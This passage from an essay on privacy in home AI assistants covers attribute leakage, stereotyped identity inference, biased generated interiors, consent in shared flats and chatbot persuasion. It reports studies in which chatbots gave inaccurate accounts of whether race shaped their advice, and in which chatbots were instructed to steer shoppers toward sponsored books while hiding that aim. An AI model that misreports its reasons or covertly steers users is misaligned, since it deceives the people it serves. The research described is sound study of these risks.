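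Two further tests suggest that small changes won't solve the problem. Letting GPT-6.1-Sol reason for longer made it state fewer secrets under the ordinary prompt, but did much less to reduce what the recipient could infer. Removing the name of the condition from the stored records made almost no difference under the privacy prompt. A record that listed only glucose monitors and insulin led to the same kind of request as one that also contained the word "diabetes". If Tomek deleted "poor sleeper" from his profile but left the log of his nights, an assistant might still ask a hotel for a quiet room away from the lifts, which the researchers found to be a cue for insomnia.

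The gap between stating a fact and implying it is probably smaller than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues counted a direct disclosure only if the reply contained a word from a fixed list. The list for Judaism was "Jewish", "Judaism" and "Jew", so a request for a certified kosher meal counted as an indirect cue. Most people would say that such a request, or one for insulin storage, comes very close to stating the fact.

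The headline figures also reflect worse conditions than a user would typically face. The assistant wrote five replies for each case, and the case counted as a leak if any of them revealed the attribute, whereas a real assistant would normally send one. The recipient had three guesses (with only one, the range for the same three models is 13% to 21%). It also had instructions to look for private attributes, whereas a busy hotel clerk may just note that someone wants a fridge. All the users were invented, and no human recipient took part.

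However, the test covers only one message at a time. A colleague who arranges Paula's travel for years would see many such requests and have many more clues to combine. Following a system over time, which is Salha-Galvan and Xu's first requirement, would reveal this, but InferPriv does not do so.

Huang and colleagues want assistants to stay helpful, so they suggest that when a reply could still reveal something sensitive, the assistant should explain the risk and ask the user to approve the message. This would work well for Paula, who has her own account. But if Ruth asks the assistant in the flat to book a hotel for herself and Tomek, the warning would appear on her phone. If it said that a request for blackout curtains may reveal insomnia, Ruth would learn for certain that Tomek has insomnia, which the hotel might only have guessed.

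## Whether an inferred identity fits the person

When the assistant infers that Tomek sleeps badly, it is making a guess about him as an individual. It can also infer that he belongs to a group, such as Poles, men or people on low incomes, and then furnish his room with what that group is supposed to like. But he may not belong to the group, and even if he does, he may not share its tastes.

### What a group average does to everyone else

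Suppose 60 of every 100 people in some group prefer dark wooden furniture and the other 40 prefer pale. A system that shows all of them dark furniture fails the 40. It does worse if it has to guess who belongs. If a fifth of the people it puts in the group are outsiders, and only 30% of outsiders prefer dark wood, then dark furniture suits

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

of the people who see it, which is little better than tossing a coin.

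You might expect the sales figures to expose the mistake, but people often take what is in front of them. Say that 80% of people accept a sofa in the style they prefer and 50% accept one in the other style, because they need a sofa. Even if the system has identified the group perfectly, 100 members would produce these totals:

everyone sees dark: 60 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.50 = 68 acceptances

everyone sees pale: 40 × 0.80 + 60 × 0.50 = 62 acceptances

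A company that showed only dark furniture would record 68% acceptance and might conclude that it had understood the group's taste well. If it had shown only pale furniture, it would have found nearly as much support for the conclusion that the group preferred pale. Of the 68 people who accepted the dark furniture, 20 would rather have had the pale. Showing everybody both styles would reveal this, but would take up some space on the screen.

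Chatbots do seem to fall back on group averages. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, tested whether OpenAI's models could pick up preferences that users reveal only in passing, for example in an email they want polished. The 1,000 users were invented. Some of their preferences fitted the stereotype of their group, some went against it and others were neutral. The models got 48.9% of the stereotypical preferences right, 41.6% of the neutral ones and 33.0% of those that went against the stereotype. The conversations contained evidence for all three kinds, so a system that relied only on what users said should have done about equally well on each. (Another language model wrote the users and judged what was stereotypical, so the categories may not match what real people would consider typical.)

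### How identity enters a profile

A system can pick up someone's supposed identity in several ways, and each can mislead it:

- Stated fields. Ruth entered her age during set-up, but the person in the kitchen may be Tomek.
- Names. "Tomek" suggests Poland, though his family may have left three generations ago.
- Dialect. Dalia's speech may indicate where she grew up, but not how she would furnish a flat.
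- Location. A low earner can live on an expensive street.
- Purchases. A household that buys halal meat may be Muslim, or may live next door to a good halal butcher.
- Photographs of the home. The heavy oak wardrobe may belong to the landlord.

*Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Pentland and colleagues, 2025) found that purchases contain information about people's gender, race and health. But a language model may interpret them using stereotypes. In *The LLM Wears Prada*, Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025) gave five models the Amazon histories of 3,449 Americans, averaging 272 purchases each, and asked whether each buyer was male or female. The models scored between 0.67 and 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They linked cosmetics and household goods with women, and tools and electronics with men. All five associated vehicle lift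 kits and DVD players with men, although women in the data bought both more often than men did.

Telling the models not to rely on stereotypes made them more hesitant, and they declined to answer in 2% to 7% of cases. But their scores barely changed, and stereotyped reasoning still appeared in their explanations. The researchers also left out everyone who shared an account. Ruth's account contains two people's shopping, so a model would probably do worse on it.

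### Experiments on perceived identity

The larger question is whether a guess about identity changes what people get. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent 120,000 artificial requests to seven chatbots, asking them to recommend universities, or neighbourhoods in three American cities. Some of the invented users stated their race, while others hinted at it, for example by mentioning that they volunteered with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The researchers then looked up the racial make-up of each place the chatbots recommended.

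Both statements and hints moved the recommendations towards places with more residents or students of the user's race, although hints had a smaller effect. When asked whether race had influenced the results, the chatbots gave unreliable answers. The neighbourhoods Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended averaged 12.5% Black residents when the user revealed nothing about race. For Black users, the average was 36.5% when the chatbot said race had played a part, but still 17.1% when it did not acknowledge any influence. Even when only dialect varied, the chatbots seemed to associate Hispanic users with cooking and Asian users with eating, tending to call areas "chef-friendly" for the first group and "foodie-friendly" for the second.

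Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied how three small, openly available models infer a user's identity. They scripted 14,000 conversations in which a user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. They then used a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal state, to see which group the model had assigned to the user. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, such as miso soup, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Google's Gemma, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Meta's Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

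The probe may have partly detected the topic of Asian food rather than an assumption about the user, so the models' responses are better evidence. When users asked directly what their race was, the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But when one user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating an identity helped, but it did not always prevent a wrong inference. When users gave their gender at the start and then discussed interests associated with another gender, the probe read the wrong gender from Llama in up to 38.6% of conversations. Llama was among the less suggestible models in this test. A man who tells the assistant he is a man and then asks about curtain fabric might still get recommendations meant for women.

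*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest of these experiments, complicates the earlier findings. It tested three models, including GPT-5.2, with 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement. The models' responses depended more on how race was signalled than on which race it was. Responses to Black and White users were almost the same when the type of signal was the same, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.66 for users of the same race when the signals differed.

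The direction of the bias also changed. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals produced clearly opposite results about which race fared better. The result of an audit that used only one signal would have differed from the majority result across signals about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. This is a good reason to be cautious about experiments that use only names or only hobbies. A company that tests its assistant with Polish names and finds no problem has learned little about how the assistant treats a Polish accent.

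Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to infer each user's race. In most combinations, the advice followed the inferred race more closely than the race the researchers had signalled. For example, GPT-5.2's salary suggestions differed by about $1,200 depending on whether it classified the user as Black or White, while the signalled race made no significant difference. So a user whom a system misclassifies may well be treated as a member of the other group.

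None of these tests involved furnishing a home. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer, and reports significant differences in the products models suggest for different race and gender groups. There is less evidence on how people experience such guesses over months. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the long-term effects of personalised chatbots, instructed its models not to speculate about users' attributes, and describes the effect of inferred traits as an important research gap.

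### Generated rooms

An assistant that designs interiors can add a second layer of stereotype. If it guesses that Tomek is Polish, it may prompt an image generator for a Polish living room, and the image will reflect whatever stereotypes of Polish homes the generator has learned.

When a request to an image generator names no country, the image tends to look American. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) compared images from plain requests, such as one for a kitchen, with images from requests that also named North America, Asia or Africa. The plain version was closest to the North American one for 96% of kitchens and 99% of armchairs. The comparison didn't include Europe, so a kitchen that looked European could have counted as North American. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found the same pattern for kitchens, front doors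 and beds in three versions of Stable Diffusion, and the images for Africa consistently showed stereotypes of poverty. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) also reports that default images resemble the United States.

These generators learn from captioned pictures, many of them from the web and a disproportionate number from Western countries. The captions probably add to the bias. Someone who photographs an ordinary fitted kitchen in Nairobi has little reason to label it "kitchen in Kenya", but a charity that photographs a very poor one has a reason to. A generator trained on both would learn to associate the word "Kenya" with very poor kitchens.

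Naming a country can also remove most of the variety. For *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) generated 160,000 images of ten everyday things, including houses, chairs and stoves, in 16 countries. One version of Stable Diffusion made 99% of Egyptian houses out of stone and 88% of British ones out of brick. The researchers measure variety by the effective number of answers, which is

exp(−Σ p ln p)

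where p is the share of images showing each answer. Five equally common building materials would give 5. If the remaining 1% of Egyptian houses were all made of one other material, the result would be 1.06, so in effect the generator knows one kind of Egyptian house.

Basu and colleagues also found that images of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorer and more worn than those of the United States, Britain or Japan. An AI model scored the images. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of people from those countries, but the researchers could not find Nigerian participants for that check.

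Some of the cliché is introduced before the image is generated. Commercial systems often use a language model to rewrite the request first, and users usually can't turn this off or see the new wording. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected the rewritten requests from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They started with 280 everyday descriptions, such as "a living room", and repeated each one for 31 combinations of language and place.

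Adding the United States changed the rewritten text least. For non-Western and non-English-speaking places, the systems added far more, and used the same narrow set of words for unrelated subjects. This repetition is harder to defend than the differences between places, since users would want some difference between a living room in Italy and one in Japan.

Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting causes stereotyping by giving both the original and the rewritten requests to two generators that do no rewriting. They conclude that it causes some of the stereotyping in the images. The test covered only the United States, Britain, Australia and India, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. But it suggests that a company could reduce stereotyping in its generated rooms by changing or removing the rewriting step, without retraining the generator.

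### What real homes look like

Photographs of actual homes give a designer much less reason to start from nationality. Yao and Ma (2025), in *Global Domestic Interiors in Transition*, analysed more than 100,000 Airbnb pictures from nine cities and found 39 objects, including sofas, kettles and bowls, that formed a common core of living rooms, dining rooms and kitchens. Cities differed mainly in materials, colours and architecture, such as brick walls in New York and ceiling beams in Barcelona. The only two objects that distinguished Tokyo were a metal television stand and a plastic air conditioner, which a generator probably wouldn't put in a "Japanese" room.

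Yao and Ma think a city's architectural history explains more of the visual difference than culture in general does. If that is right, the building may be a better guide than the tenant's ethnicity, and the system can learn about the building without profiling anyone. Airbnb is an odd sample, though, because hosts furnish for visitors, which could make homes look more alike or lead hosts to play up local character.

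Income matters too. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) used 38,479 photographs from homes in 63 countries, each labelled with the household's income. In its comparison of Nigeria, Colombia and India, beds, floors, toilets and backyards in poor homes tended to resemble those in poor homes elsewhere, not those in rich ones. A system that infers only that someone is Nigerian would therefore miss one of the biggest differences between two Nigerian homes.

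The researchers measured resemblance with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to words and is bad at recognising poor homes. For toilets, toilet paper and wardrobes, it found more than 80% of the relevant photographs from the richest quarter of the collection but under 15% of those from the poorest. CLIP may therefore rate poor homes as similar partly because of this weakness. In fact, Nwatu and colleagues found that the same item took more varied forms in poorer homes, where people had to improvise.

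A company could respond by guessing income as well, but that is one of the facts that models infer least accurately.

### Ignoring culture also imposes a default

A system that ignores identity can still favour one group. When Kantharuban and colleagues removed every sign of race from their requests, the stereotypes disappeared, but the recommendations still suited White users best. White users got similar results whether or not they mentioned their race, whereas others had to disclose theirs to get recommendations that fitted them equally well. A furniture catalogue that ignores culture could likewise show everyone American kitchens.

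Some people also want a home that reflects their culture or religion, with a quiet corner for prayer, for example, or a kitchen with separate space for meat and dairy. Kirk and colleagues list better representation of diverse groups among the benefits of personalisation, and "essentialism and profiling" among its risks. The same feature can bring either the benefit or the risk, depending on whether the family asked for it.

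Telling a model someone's culture doesn't guarantee that its responses will fit them. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared GPT models' answers to a values survey with those of people around the world. By default, the models' answers resembled those of Western cultures. Asking the models to answer as someone from a particular country generally improved the match, but for 19% to 29% of countries and territories it didn't help or made the match worse. In the recommendation experiment, some users said outright that they were Black, yet the neighbourhoods that one Llama model suggested to them contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents.

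People also disagree about which stereotypes are harmful. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Swiss participants noticed stereotypes in generated images of Switzerland but did not much mind, because the country promotes the same idealised picture to tourists. Ugandan participants worried that the stereotyped images of their country would put tourists off. A company can't settle this by banning every recognisable symbol, or by asking one community and applying its answer to another.

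### Asking, showing and correcting

For most furniture, the system can avoid the problem by asking about the furniture. To find out whether Tomek likes dark or pale wood, it can show him one of each. His answer is better evidence than his ethnicity, and less sensitive. Where prayer space or kitchen layout matters, the system can offer the options to everyone, so nobody has to state a religion.

Answering questions takes effort, and Kirk and colleagues warn that minority groups may have to answer more of them because the defaults suit them less well. Ruth might be happy with the first catalogue she sees, while Tomek has to answer ten questions. A company can reduce this unfairness by starting with a varied catalogue, but probably can't eliminate it.

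When a system does guess a user's identity, it could tell them, "We chose these because we think you may be Polish." Kantharuban et al. and Neplenbroek et al. both argue that people should know when a system has inferred their identity and be able to control how it uses the inference. The notice should come from a record of what the system used, since chatbots give unreliable answers when asked what they used. It also has to reach the person it concerns, which is hard when a household shares one account.

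Sometimes an assistant may have no guess about a user's identity to show them. OLMo-2, one of three models that Tonneau and colleagues tested, never identified a user as Black from African American dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. It responded to the wording without putting the user in any category that an explanation could mention. To detect this, a company would have to compare what the assistant offers to people who ask for the same thing in different ways.

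Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct wrong guesses by adjusting the models' internal state, which worked better when the user had stated an identity. If that identity clashed with the stereotypes, they could push the model back towards it. By the end of the conversation, the model treated the stated group as the most likely in over 77% of cases, and in all cases for many groups. When the user had stated nothing, they tried pushing the model towards having no information, but its indirect answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. At least with this method, Tomek could correct a wrong guess by stating his ethnicity, but he couldn't stop the model from guessing if he preferred not to disclose it.

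*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by the Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, proposes a new right that would make companies responsible for justifying high-risk inferences before using them. These are inferences that invade privacy or could damage someone's reputation, and that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. The company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to its purpose, and whether the data and method are reliable. People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable.

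This would deal with some bad designs. A name is a poor basis for guessing ethnicity, and ethnicity has little to do with which sofa someone needs, so the company would struggle to justify the inference however accurate its software was. Tomek would not have to discover the guess first, which is an advantage over a right to correct it.

However, the right might not cover the kitchen screen, because a choice of sofa may not count as an important decision, even if hundreds of small choices added up to a home that didn't suit Tomek. "Reasonable" is also vague, and the company would be the first to interpret it. The company might resist explaining its methods by calling them trade secrets. A method can also be reliable for a group while failing many of its members. The company could prove that 60% of Tomek's group prefers dark wood and still be wrong about him.

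Testing how accurately a company guesses ethnicity creates another privacy problem, because the company needs to know the true ethnicity of at least some of the people it tests. Volunteers could supply this, but they may differ from other customers and are unlikely to include people who never opened an account, such as a cleaner. For an ordinary furniture catalogue, it would be simpler not to infer ethnicity.

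## Whether consent works in shared and changing environments

A company that wants to guess how Tomek sleeps or where his family comes from could first ask for his consent. EU law sets five conditions for valid consent, and all of them are hard to meet in a shared flat.

### Five conditions and three people

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, and requires that it be as easy to withdraw as to give. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain that consent is invalid if someone feels compelled to agree or would suffer for refusing. They give the example of a photo-editing app that won't work unless users turn on location tracking and accept targeted advertising. The users' consent is invalid because editing photos requires neither. Ruth's consent would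 be invalid for the same reason if an assistant heated the flat only if she also accepted furniture offers.

Suppose the company avoids that mistake and gives Ruth separate switches for heating and shopping. The conditions then look like this:

| Condition | Ruth, who set it up | Tomek, who lives there | Dalia, who cleans there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely given | Yes | Doubtful, if refusing means a quarrel or moving out | Unlikely, if she fears losing the work |
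| Specific | Yes | No, because nobody asked him | No, because nobody asked her |
| Informed | Partly, since she may not foresee the inferences | Only as far as Ruth explains it | She may not know there is a microphone |
| Unambiguous | Yes, she tapped "agree" | No, walking past a sensor isn't agreement | No |
| Easy to withdraw | Yes | Only with Ruth's password | Only by asking Ruth |

The Board doubts that employees can freely agree to cameras at work, because employees depend on their employer. It makes an exception where refusing has no adverse consequences for them. For example, if a film crew is coming to the office, the employer can offer an equivalent desk elsewhere to anyone who doesn't want to appear. Ruth could do something similar by switching off the microphone on Thursday mornings. The Board says that such imbalances of power can also arise outside formal employment, so its concern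 could apply to Dalia even if she is self-employed.

Ruth can easily ask the other two for consent, but she may have no legal duty to ask Tomek. Under recital 18 of the GDPR, the law doesn't apply to what an individual does purely as a personal or household activity, though it is less clear whether this covers Ruth recording someone she pays. The company can't use that exemption, but it deals only with Ruth, so it has no easy way to ask Tomek.

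The GDPR allows personal data to be used without consent on five other grounds. Even when people do consent, that isn't always enough, because the European Data Protection Board says that data minimisation still applies.

### Cleaners, housemates, guests and children

Real domestic workers describe much worse situations than Dalia's. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK about smart cameras and speakers in their employers' homes. One nanny had worked in a house with cameras in her bedroom, which her contract didn't mention. Other contracts referred vaguely to "CCTV" or "security systems", terms that could cover a camera that detects a baby crying and so records how quickly the nanny responds.

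Several workers felt unable to refuse a job with intrusive monitoring because they might lose their income or visa, or end up on an agency's blacklist. He et al. call the workers' consent "largely nominal". The effects of data collection could also outlast the job. One worker found a predecessor's name still stored in the household's system and wondered what it would keep about her.

Not everyone objected to being recorded. Some workers thought footage could protect them in a dispute, and one felt safer in a house with more than 20 cameras. Another worker asked her employer to move a camera from a bedroom to the living room, and the employer agreed. Other employers refused similar requests, so negotiation can work only when the employer is willing.

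These interviews show how somebody can know about a camera, dislike it and still agree to it. They can't be used to estimate how common bedroom cameras are. The researchers heard only the workers' side and didn't inspect any devices.

Even when no employer is involved, housemates and relatives may have little control over the devices in their home. One participant's father had bought the family's cameras, and only he could manage, delete or share the recordings. He et al. call people in this position "passenger" users, a term that also fits Tomek. They cite research showing that the person who installs a device generally sets the terms of its use, and that guests' willingness to share data depends partly on how much they trust the owner. Another study they cite found that owners were more reluctant to tell domestic workers about devices than to tell friends or family. The people with the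 least power to refuse these devices may therefore also be the least likely to know about them.

If someone's abusive partner is the account holder, asking that partner to delete a recording could be dangerous, so any control that depends on the account holder's cooperation is useless to the person being abused.

Children raise a different problem, because a parent can consent for them and also be the person they want privacy from. Some employers asked domestic workers to check what children, mostly aged 6 to 12, had said to a smart speaker. One worker felt that this invaded both her own privacy and the child's. Requiring a parent's consent might be a reasonable check on the speaker's manufacturer, but it doesn't stop the parent from reading everything the child has said to the speaker.

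He and colleagues recommend a guest mode that pauses recording or analysis, a display of which sensors are active, and automatic deletion of a worker's data when the job ends. These measures would help Dalia more than a consent form because they don't require her to refuse her employer anything.

### How the screen changes the answer

Ruth at least saw a set-up screen, but its design may have influenced her answer. The best evidence on this comes from cookie banners, the pop-ups in which websites ask to store small files that can track visitors. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) describes an experiment with 563 American internet users. Participants installed a browser extension that showed them one of six banners at random when they visited a new site. The extension then passed their choice to the site if the site allowed it. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites,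 then browsed as usual for a week.

When the banner showed every option equally, people browsing ordinarily accepted all cookies in 61% of choices, rejected them in 14% and closed the banner in 22%. Moving "reject all" behind an extra click cut rejections by 9.4 percentage points, or about two-thirds. On the assigned sites, where people already rejected cookies more often, rejections fell by 17.8 points. Hiding "accept all" instead cut acceptance by 43 points in ordinary browsing. Colours and the order of the buttons changed acceptance by less than 4 points.

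About 52% of people also thought that closing the banner would reject cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance. After adjusting for these beliefs, the researchers estimated that about 62% of choices were meant as acceptance and 30% as rejection. This supports defenders of informed choice, because most acceptance seems to have been sincere, but it also means that people wanted to reject cookies about twice as often as they clicked "reject".

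A later version of the paper, Lin's *Designing Consent* (2026), reports that people in a European survey had similar privacy attitudes and preferences about consent screens. Still, a home assistant may put more pressure on people than a website. A visitor who dislikes a cookie banner can go to another site, but Ruth has already paid for the assistant and fixed its screen to the kitchen wall before it prompts her to agree.

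Even a clear refusal may have no effect. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites a study of 97,000 EU websites, in which 65.4% of those with a reject option still placed analytics or advertising cookies after the visitor had said no. Researchers can check websites for this, but it is much harder to find out whether a company has stopped using Tomek's motion data on its own servers.

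### Whether people understand what they accept

Better writing would help people understand consent requests. *Senseful Consense* (Bećirović, Dao and colleagues, 2026) analysed banner texts from 200 websites and showed that plain language could lower their reading level from that of a college graduate to that of a 12- or 13-year-old. However, many banners omitted legally required information, which rewriting couldn't supply.

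People may also skip a clear text. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents saw the app's privacy policy in one of six designs, then took a six-question quiz that required at least five correct answers to pass. With plain text, the typical parent spent 10 seconds on the policy, and only 17% passed. Of those who also saw illustrated slides repeating the main points, 42% passed, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers couldn't show that any design reliably beat plain text.

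In three of the designs, parents could consent whatever their quiz score. Of those who failed, 97.3% consented, as did 96.9% of those who passed. These similar rates could mean that consent is meaningless, or that the parents who failed might have made the same choice with better information, since those who understood the policy accepted it too. The study can't settle this, because the parents were judging an app for an imaginary request and may have had little reason to refuse.

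Ma and colleagues tested a stricter standard called demonstrably informed consent, under which a company must show that the person understood the important terms. In three of the study's designs, parents who failed a quiz could review the material and try again, but could not consent if they failed twice. Of the 151 parents, 67 passed on the first or second attempt, so the rule blocked the other 56% from consenting. In the most demanding design, 44% of parents found the process a burden, compared with 17% for plain text.

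Few companies would choose to turn away more than half their customers, but customers needn't understand every clause to meet the standard. Before analysing anyone's night-time activity, the assistant could ask one question to test whether they know that the system might guess at health problems from their use of lights and heating. Anyone who answered wrongly would learn the most important fact about the product, and their heating would still work while they decided whether to allow the analysis.

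### Solove's objection and the best reply

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), Daniel Solove, the law professor whose taxonomy of privacy harms appears earlier, argues that individuals can't protect their privacy by making one choice after another, even with well-designed consent screens. Many people don't read notices, or lack the expertise to judge what might follow from agreeing to them. Even someone who read and understood every notice would face too many organisations to manage, and couldn't foresee how separate pieces of data would later be combined. Harm might also build up from hundreds of disclosures that each seemed worthwhile.

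Suppose the flat has ten devices, each with its own consent screen. Ruth makes ten decisions, but a company could combine data from 45 pairs of devices and 120 groups of three. None of the screens covers the combination of data from the bedroom light, the thermostat and the shopping account, which leads to the mattress.

Responding to consent banners also takes time, even for people who don't read the privacy policies. Farronato and colleagues found that people spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a banner with no hidden options and visited about 53 different websites in a week. If every site had a banner, that would take about six and a half minutes a week.

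Solove doesn't conclude that lawmakers should abolish consent. Banning a use of data would also deny it to people who understand and want it, such as the neighbour with epilepsy. The dilemma in his title is that consent protects people poorly, but replacing it can take away choices that some of them value.

The best reply to Solove is to let people make one general choice and require companies to follow it. Some browsers can already tell every website that the user doesn't want it to sell or share their data. In the experiment by Farronato and colleagues, 62.4% of participants preferred browser-level controls to separate banners. They estimated that a single browser-level choice would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than the best possible banners, mainly because it saves time. In a May 2026 revision of the paper, they say that browser-level controls improve welfare 150% more than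 a ban on manipulative designs. This relative advantage is smaller than their earlier figures implied, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Both versions still favour the single choice.

PYMNTS's *Contextual Consent* (2026) describes a field experiment on a large digital platform, which found that a decision about one request can affect decisions about others. This may be another reason to treat consent decisions together. If Ruth says yes to the heating and then keeps tapping yes, the company may learn little from her fourth answer about what she thinks of that request.

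A general setting would solve much of the problem of scale, and it would work well for a simple instruction such as "never use my data for advertising". It would help less with unforeseen combinations, since Ruth can't give sensible general instructions about inferences she hasn't imagined. In a shared flat, a single household setting would also reflect only Ruth's choices. Each resident would need their own setting, and the system would have to follow the strictest one whenever it couldn't tell people apart. This would sometimes annoy Ruth, but otherwise she could give away Tomek's data on his behalf.

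### Showing people the inferences

If people can't foresee what a system will infer, a company could show them the system's inferences and ask for consent again. Monteiro and colleagues tried something similar with 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. Their tool drew inferences from each person's exported chat history. Participants each rated six inferences that stood out to them and six that the tool judged especially sensitive, except for one person who had only 11, for a total of 215.

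The 18 participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. On a scale of 1 to 5, they averaged 4.33 for feeling interested, 1.67 for feeling upset, and about 4 for comfort with the inferences. But 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Some people disliked inferences that misrepresented them. One person had pasted in a job advert, and the tool treated its details as facts about them. It also inferred a habit from another person's single request, and drew inferences from what someone else had typed into a shared account. In total, 22 inferences were inaccurate and uncomfortable, while 15 were accurate but still uncomfortable, so a company that corrected every mistake would still leave some people uncomfortable.

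People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when the inferences also surprised them. Average comfort was 3.17 for inferences that people found intrusive but not surprising, and 1.74 for those that were both. This matters for consent because people who are surprised by an inference did not expect it when they agreed.

Participants also cared who would use the inferences. Their average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used them to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used them to show relevant adverts, and 2.34 when outside tools used them to take actions. This fits contextual integrity, since people had chosen to deal with the platform but not with the advertisers or outside tools. Similarly, in the cookie experiment, 83% of the few choices that accepted only some kinds of cookie included those for preferences and functionality, but just 7% included those for advertising.

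A sample of 18 people is good for discovering what kinds of things bother people and for comparing how the same person reacts to different uses, but not for estimating how many people feel a certain way. Even if the 18 had been a random sample of ChatGPT users, 14 out of 18 would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 55% to 91%. The sample wasn't random, because participants were younger and more familiar with AI than most people, and anyone very worried about privacy might not have uploaded their chat history to a research tool. The 215 ratings don't fix this, because they come from the same 18 people.

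A larger survey suggests that the general public may be less relaxed. Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, asked 525 people in the United States and 525 in Germany about augmented reality devices that track eye movements. Participants were generally concerned once they knew what such devices could infer. They minded inferences about sexual preference or identity more than those about alertness or stress, and Germans were more concerned than Americans. However, they were responding to imaginary situations, while Monteiro's participants saw inferences about themselves. People may find the description of an inference more alarming than an actual inference about something mundane, such as an interest in gardening.

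### New uses after the first yes

Companies can change what they do with data long after someone agrees to share it. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would start using people's text and voice conversations with its AI features to personalise content and adverts. The change took effect in most regions that December. For example, Meta said, someone who chats about hiking might see adverts for hiking boots. It said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to choose adverts, but people who used the AI features could not opt out of the change altogether.

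OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and let users turn off personalised adverts. This falls between the options that Monteiro and colleagues tested, since the platform keeps the data but uses it to sell advertising. In their survey, using an inference for advertising always meant sharing it with advertisers, so the results can't show which of the two people object to. OpenAI's promise should reassure people who dislike advertisers seeing the inference, but it won't reassure people who dislike advertising based on their troubles.

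A company can also remove a privacy option that people relied on when they bought a device. In March 2025 Amazon withdrew a setting that let owners of some Echo speakers have their voice commands processed on the device. According to WashU's *How Alexa is listening*, a university page about the change, all commands now go to Amazon's cloud. People who don't let Amazon save their recordings also lose Voice ID, the feature that recognises who is speaking. Amazon said that very few customers had used the withdrawn setting. Those customers, however few, were presumably the ones who cared most about it, and they had to accept the change or stop using a speaker they had paid for. The European Data Protection Board doesn't regard consent as free when refusing it carries substantial extra costs.

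The US Federal Trade Commission and the state of New Jersey alleged that the television maker Vizio had collected second-by-second viewing data from 11 million televisions without properly telling people, and had sold it to other companies. Vizio had installed the tracking software remotely on some older sets after people had bought them. In 2017 it agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle the charges. The court order required it to delete data collected before March 2016 and to get express consent before collecting viewing data in future.

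Asking for consent again is clearly better than silently changing how data is used. But a television records what the whole household watches, and anyone holding the remote can agree to new terms. If the company behind the assistant decided to sell advertising based on people's movements in the flat at night, it would send the new terms to Ruth, and she might accept them without Tomek knowing.

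## Whether personal data makes steering more effective

If Ruth accepted those terms, the company could use Tomek's movements at night to choose what the kitchen screen advertises. This might make the adverts work better, but an AI system may also be able to steer people without any data about them. In that case, deleting Tomek's profile would do little to protect him.

To find out whether personal data makes a system better at steering people, and not just whether the system steers them, researchers have to run the same system with the same aim, once with the data and once without it. Suppose that 20% of shoppers choose a certain mattress when nobody promotes it, 60% choose it after talking to a chatbot instructed to sell it, and 63% choose it when the same chatbot can also read their profiles. The total increase is 43 percentage points, but the profiles account for only three of them. Comparing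 only the first and last groups would wrongly attribute all 43 points to personal data.

### Steering without a profile

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe two experiments in which 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used a search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

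| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

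A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

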